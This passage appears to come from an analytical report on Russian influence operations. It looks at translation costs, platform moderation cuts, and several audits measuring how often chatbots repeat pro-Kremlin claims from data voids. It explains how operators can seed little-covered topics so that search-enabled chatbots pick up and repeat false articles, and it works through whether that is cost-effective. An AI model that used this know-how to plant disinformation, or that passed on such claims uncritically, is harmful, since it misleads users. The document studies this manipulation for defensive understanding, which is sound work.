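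The platform's total bill is much higher than the operator's, because the operator translates only its own posts and the platform doesn't know which ones those are. Suppose the operator's 10,000 Estonian messages are among 10 million posts in Estonian. Translating everything would cost the platform $10,000, a thousand times what the operator spent. A large company can afford that, and a cheaper model would reduce the cost, but mistakes are harder to deal with. If the software wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts, it will produce about 100,000 false alarms, ten times the number of posts from the operator. Checking them at a minute each would take one person about 1,700 hours.

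The operator can also tolerate more errors than a platform can. If one translated comment in ten is clumsy, the operator loses a few readers, but a platform that wrongly deletes one genuine comment in ten will soon anger users and regulators. Platforms can reduce the work by checking only posts that spread widely or come from suspicious accounts. They can also remove thousands of posts at once by taking down a network, an advantage the operator can't match with better translation.

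Platforms may also prefer to keep the savings. According to Euronews (2024), TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, including six for Estonian. Two years later it had 3,738, a fall of 41%, and Social Media Today reports that software alone carried out 94.1% of its removals. Stricter rules on who counts as speaking a language took effect in between, so TikTok may have cut its language coverage by less than the figures for each language suggest. Meta said in a newsroom post, quoted by RTÉ, that it would rely less on outside companies for moderation over the next few years as it introduces more advanced AI.

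Meta's early results are encouraging, but they concern problems other than influence operations. It says its software stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that user reports of fake celebrity accounts fell by 80%. It has not broken these results down by language. An AI system that covers Latvian can still miss sarcasm that a local would understand at once.

### Seven answers in ten

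Operators can also use chatbots to reach people who would never visit their sites. Many chatbots search the web before answering, so a false article can end up in an answer even if nobody has read it.

The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that rates the reliability of websites, questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). It obtained 128 answers from each model. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

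GDI chose data voids, which are subjects that pro-Kremlin sites write about and mainstream outlets barely mention. For example, it asked chatbots whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, Russia had not. Russian state media had reported the capture, and no mainstream outlet had contradicted it. Mistral answered yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it could find no independent confirmation.

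Both answers count as repeating the claim, although they would leave a reader with different impressions. According to GDI, 48% of the Mistral answers that repeated a claim stated it as fact, compared with 28% for Claude. As shares of all answers, the figures are about 34% and 20%, which better indicate how often a reader would be misinformed. Answers also vary by chance. When GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times, the answers ranged from flatly denying there was any evidence to flatly confirming the claim.

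Other audits found lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
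| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| ISD | Five topics about the war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten narrow false claims and three widely debunked ones | Confirming the claim | 5% |

The NewsGuard figure comes from an audit of ten chatbots, reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues criticised this audit for using obscure questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They reused five of its questions, wrote five equally narrow ones and added three about claims that major outlets had widely debunked.

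In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, how often chatbots cited Pravda sites depended on the type of question. They did so in 34 answers: 14 to NewsGuard's questions (9% of those answers), 20 to the other narrow questions (12.5%), and none to questions about the three widely debunked claims. The chatbots and the dates were the same, so the questions explain the difference. The authors conclude that chatbots cite these sites because they lack better sources, rather than because Russia has successfully "groomed" them by flooding the web.

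The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for ISD, collected 300 chatbot answers in five languages. The chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions slanted towards Russia, and 24% of answers to demands for evidence supporting a pro-Russian view. An answer can cite a source without agreeing with it, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from the other audits.

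None of the audits measures how often ordinary users get false answers, which depends on how often they ask about subjects in a data void. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of answers about such subjects and almost never elsewhere. If one question in a hundred is about such a subject, the overall rate is 0.7%. If only one in ten thousand is, the rate is 0.007%. The AI companies could estimate the share of questions about these subjects from their records, but outsiders can only guess.

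Results may also depend on which version of a model is tested. When the think tank Demos published a similar study in July 2026, OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, not the public ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished its raw models from its finished product.

### Is it worth publishing in a small language?

Translating articles to reach people through chatbots can look attractive to an operator even if it rarely succeeds. Doppelganger paid about $2.75 per click for its advertisements, and a machine translation of an article costs about eight cents. If one article in 34 reached a single additional person through a chatbot, translation would be as good value as the advertisements, leaving aside the cost of the website.

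Few people would ask a chatbot whether Russia had captured Volnoye unless they had already heard that it had. In such cases the chatbot confirms a rumour that the operator has had to spread by other means. Chatbots can introduce a false claim when people ask something broader, such as how the war is going, but they have plenty of good sources for those questions.

The operator may not need to publish in the small language either. ISD's questions in Spanish and Italian brought up Russian sources that were mostly in English. ChatGPT cited the same English article, an RT piece reposted by an Azerbaijani site, in answer to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. Like X, the chatbot translated the material for the operator. The number of answers citing Russian sources varied little across the five languages, from 9 to 12 out of 60.

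All five of those languages have large news industries, however, and Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions only in English. The Institute of the Estonian Language has tested models in a smaller language. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the institute put 75 questions to 60 models in English, Estonian and Russian. Claude models scored best and Mistral's were in the bottom third, although a Claude model also judged the answers. According to *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), the models had to answer without searching the web, so the test measures what they learned in training and can't show whether a new article in Estonian would get into an answer.

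It seems most likely to do so when the subject is local. A scandal in an Estonian town may have no sources in English, and a handful of invented articles could outnumber the real ones. But the operator would have to know enough about the town to invent a scandal that people there would ask about. Translating TASS bulletins into Estonian, as the Pravda network does on a large scale in other languages, is much easier but adds little that a chatbot couldn't already find in English.

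Blocking known propaganda sites may not help much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included one of them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 13 of the 34 answers with the list and 10 without it, a difference too small to draw conclusions from. Other sites had presumably carried the same claims, and an operator can cheaply create more such sites.
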